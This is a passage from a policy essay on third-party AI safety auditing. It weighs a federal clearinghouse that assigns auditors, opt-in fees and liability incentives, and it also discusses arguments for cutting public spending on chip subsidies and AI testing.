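- formal accreditation, with minimum standards for auditors;
- steady funding to help new auditing firms enter the market;
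- neutral assignment, in which the clearinghouse decides which firm audits which developer.

Developers would opt in and pay fees to support the accredited auditors, but they would not choose which firm examines them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, compare it with the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. The clearinghouse would go further, because public companies still choose their own auditors from the approved firms.

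Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors to a new testing agency partly because, they argue, two Supreme Court cases have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral experts. *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerns the President's power to fire agency leaders. But the clearinghouse would itself be federal, so a president who wanted to protect a favoured company could pressure the people who accredit and assign the auditors. Publishing the assignments and the reasons for them would make such interference easier to spot.

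The opt-in fee is the weakest part. A developer that expects a bad audit can stay out, and each departure raises the fee for the others. If ten developers each paid $5 million and three left, the other seven would each have to pay about $7.1 million to maintain the $50 million budget. The system needs either a legal duty to take part or a reward for joining.

Several proposals would reward companies that opt in to independent safety checks. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety goals, licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that opt in get a trusted signal and more "legal clarity". California lawmakers have passed a bill, SB 813, to certify such organisations by 2028, and Obernolte and Trahan included independent verification in their draft federal law.

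Legal clarity could mean that a company with a good audit faces fewer lawsuits when its system causes harm. That would encourage companies to join, but it would also make a careless audit more harmful, because victims could be left both unprotected and unable to sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A reward such as easier access to government contracts would be safer, because the auditor couldn't turn it into immunity from lawsuits.

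A clearinghouse wouldn't replace CAISI's budget, because someone would still have to write the minimum standards, check that the audits work and keep the tests up to date. Fees could pay for individual audits, and appropriations for the shared methods. Desai warns that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers, so they might need a discount. Fees could rise with the amount of computing a company uses, so that the developers of the most capable models pay the most.

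### The case for spending less on both

People who want a smaller government can oppose public funding for both chips and AI safety. In their view, chip companies should pay for their own factories, AI companies should pay for their own tests, and the government should leave the money with taxpayers or use it to reduce the debt. President Trump asked Congress in 2025 to scrap the chip law and use the money to pay down the debt. Large private donations to AI safety strengthen the case against adding public money.

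This argument is stronger for chips than for testing, because a factory's owner keeps most of the profit while a published test method is a public good. Cancelling the $3.8 billion of factory money that the department hadn't awarded by July would also save 380 times as much as closing CAISI for a year.

Not every conservative critic of the chip programme wants to end it now. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* acknowledges that American chipmaking has begun to recover and recommends that policymakers watch Intel's incentives closely and lower their expectations. Abandoning half-built factories would waste some of the money already spent, so a less wasteful way to shrink chip support is to let the tax credit expire for new projects at the end of 2026 and not fund a second round.

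The government could spend less on testing without reducing the amount of testing done. A law requiring developers to pay for audits would shift most of the cost to them, and a supporter of low taxes could prefer that to a $100 million CAISI. A public body would still need to judge the companies by methods they hadn't written, and cutting one that costs $10 million a year would save very little.
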